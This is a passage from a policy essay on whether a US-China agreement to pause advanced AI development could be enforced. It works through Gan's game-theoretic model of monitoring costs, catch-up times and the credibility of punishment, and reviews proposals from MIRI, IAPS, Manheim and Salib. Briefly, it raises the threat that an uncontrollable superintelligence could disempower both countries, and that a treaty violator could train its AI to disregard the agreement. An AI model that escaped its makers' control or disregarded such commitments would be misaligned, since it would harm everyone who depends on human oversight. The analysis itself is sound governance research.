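Without an agreement, each country gets a payoff of 1.0. The agreement stops being worthwhile when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold through month 31.8. At that point, a secret project could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot hold even at the start.

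A council that is slow to decide could also shorten the agreement by months. If the leader needs two months to restart its own work after a finding, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The countries can extend the agreement by also agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research, which makes the pause more valuable to both. In Gan's example, this moves the date to month 25.5.

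The date also depends on how similar the two countries are. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At Gan's standard cost of monitoring, no agreement between them could then hold. Offering China more chips might persuade it to sign, but the added computing power would leave the United States less time to respond to a breach.

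A very unequal race also weakens the agreement. If the leader expected to end up with 60% of the control over advanced AI instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. The agreement could then last only until month 2.9.

The window shrinks because the stock of chips grows, so in this model an agreement that capped the stock as well as training would keep the window from shrinking. Gan does not examine such a cap. It would be a much greater burden on both countries, since they use the same chips to run their existing AI services. Scher and colleagues' draft takes a step in that direction by banning research into more efficient AI chips.

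The model has only two countries, and its payoffs are assumptions. It leaves out false alarms and treats the growth of computing power as fixed. The figures of 18.9 and 31.8 months are therefore useful for comparing the effects of different terms, but they do not predict how long a real treaty would last.

### Would the victim carry out its threat?

In Gan's model, a country punishes a breach by resuming its own development. This harms the punisher too, because a race between two countries is more dangerous than one country advancing alone. In the example, a country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting, so it resumes. But with the other values unchanged, it would rather wait if it thought a race had more than a 53% chance of catastrophe.

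Gan also runs the model with the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, the leader would not respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4 the response window is too short, so the agreement can hold only for the roughly four months in between. If the initial risk is only 28%, the threat is credible from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts almost no time unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

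Countries may still negotiate away a threat that passes this test, because once both have resumed, each gets 1.0, and each would get 2.5 if they agreed to stop again. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that a country cannot stop once it has started to advance, and lists renegotiation among the problems the model does not solve.

Barrett's theory suggests a milder punishment, in which the violator stays paused or gives up chips while the other country makes up the lost ground. The other country would benefit from carrying out this punishment, so it would have no reason to cancel it. Under the draft treaty, the council could order a violator to surrender chips, which might serve this purpose. But the violator would have to accept the punishment, and its engineers would still keep what they had learned. This extends Barrett's theory to a case he did not consider.

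A successful breach might also leave no later chance to punish it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* warns that a country with a large enough lead in AI could interfere with its rivals' development and build a decisive economic and eventually military advantage. Trade sanctions that take years to work would not deter a government that expected to gain that advantage within a year.

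It is uncertain how large such a lead would have to be. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, even if it does nothing until the pause ends after 36 months. Cheating therefore benefits the follower in this example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The winner might also gain nothing, because a superintelligence that its makers could not control might disempower both countries, as IAPS points out.

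*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests a punishment that could come even after a violator had built superintelligence. States would publicly agree that anyone who built it in breach of a treaty should lose more than they gained. The future AI could also learn from the agreement what it ought to put right. No government would have to bear the burden of punishing the violator. But the violator would train the AI, and could try to make it disregard the agreement.

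### Who would punish whom

Nobody has ever had to enforce an AI treaty, so any account of how members would share enforcement is an inference from other fields. In a pact between the United States and China, the victim of a breach would be the only party able to punish it, which rules out second-order free-riding, or leaving punishment to others. The United States similarly had the strongest reason to act after the Toshiba sale, and it did. With only one possible punisher, though, nobody would step in if the victim's government hesitated.

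If a third country breached the agreement, both powers could punish it, and each might wait for the other to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Two governments that met regularly in a council could settle this. A more likely problem is that one of them would protect the violator, as Russia protected Syria by vetoing the renewal of the chemical weapons investigation. The draft treaty's consensus rule would allow this too, although the other power could still act alone.

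Most other members would add little to punishing the United States or China. Many governments would be too dependent on one or both powers, or too weak, to retaliate, like many of the countries that stayed out of the trade disputes Bown studied. They would also know that the injured power had a strong reason to respond without them. They would contribute mainly by letting inspectors in and denying a violator places to hide its computing.

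The chip suppliers have more power. The Netherlands could stop ASML from servicing its machines in a country that cheated, for example, and Japan could withhold materials. But the violator would keep the chips it already had, so a supply ban would take years to weaken it, and the response window in Gan's example is a year at most. The suppliers' industries would also lose one of their largest customers.

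A large membership may matter less here than in trade, because if a breach threatened everyone's survival, each state would have far more to lose from the breach than from stopping it. In the volunteer's dilemma, somebody then nearly always acts, even in a very large group. This assumes that a single state could stop the breach, which is reasonable if the violator is small. But a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and the expected harm might be nearly as great as the danger the strike was meant to prevent.

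The stakes may also look small when punishment would work best. A training run slightly above the legal limit does not produce superintelligence, so a government could easily decide it was not worth a confrontation. By the time the danger was obvious, the violator might be too strong to stop. Scher and colleagues try to address this by treating any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, but governments would still have to believe it was one when a violation occurred.

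### Getting the two governments to agree

MIRI's *The Coalition* cites the alliance between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Germany in the Second World War to answer the objection that rivals would never cooperate on this scale. The comparison works only if governments see superintelligence as a similar threat, and Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough.

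*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. But a threat that gets a government to sign does not by itself give it a reason to comply later. If China signed only to avoid the pressure, the United States would have to maintain the threat for as long as the agreement lasted.

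The US and Chinese governments have begun with something much smaller, an official dialogue on AI that their leaders agreed to launch in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that AI was also on the agenda for President Xi's visit to the White House in September.

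MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US-China dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices. They would exclude arms control negotiations, export controls and open models. Such talks would produce no promises to enforce, so they would avoid the problem of punishment, but they would not slow anyone's AI development either. Scher and colleagues would also start modestly, with a joint declaration, limited disclosures and research on verification. Their full treaty would take effect only in the fourth of six stages.
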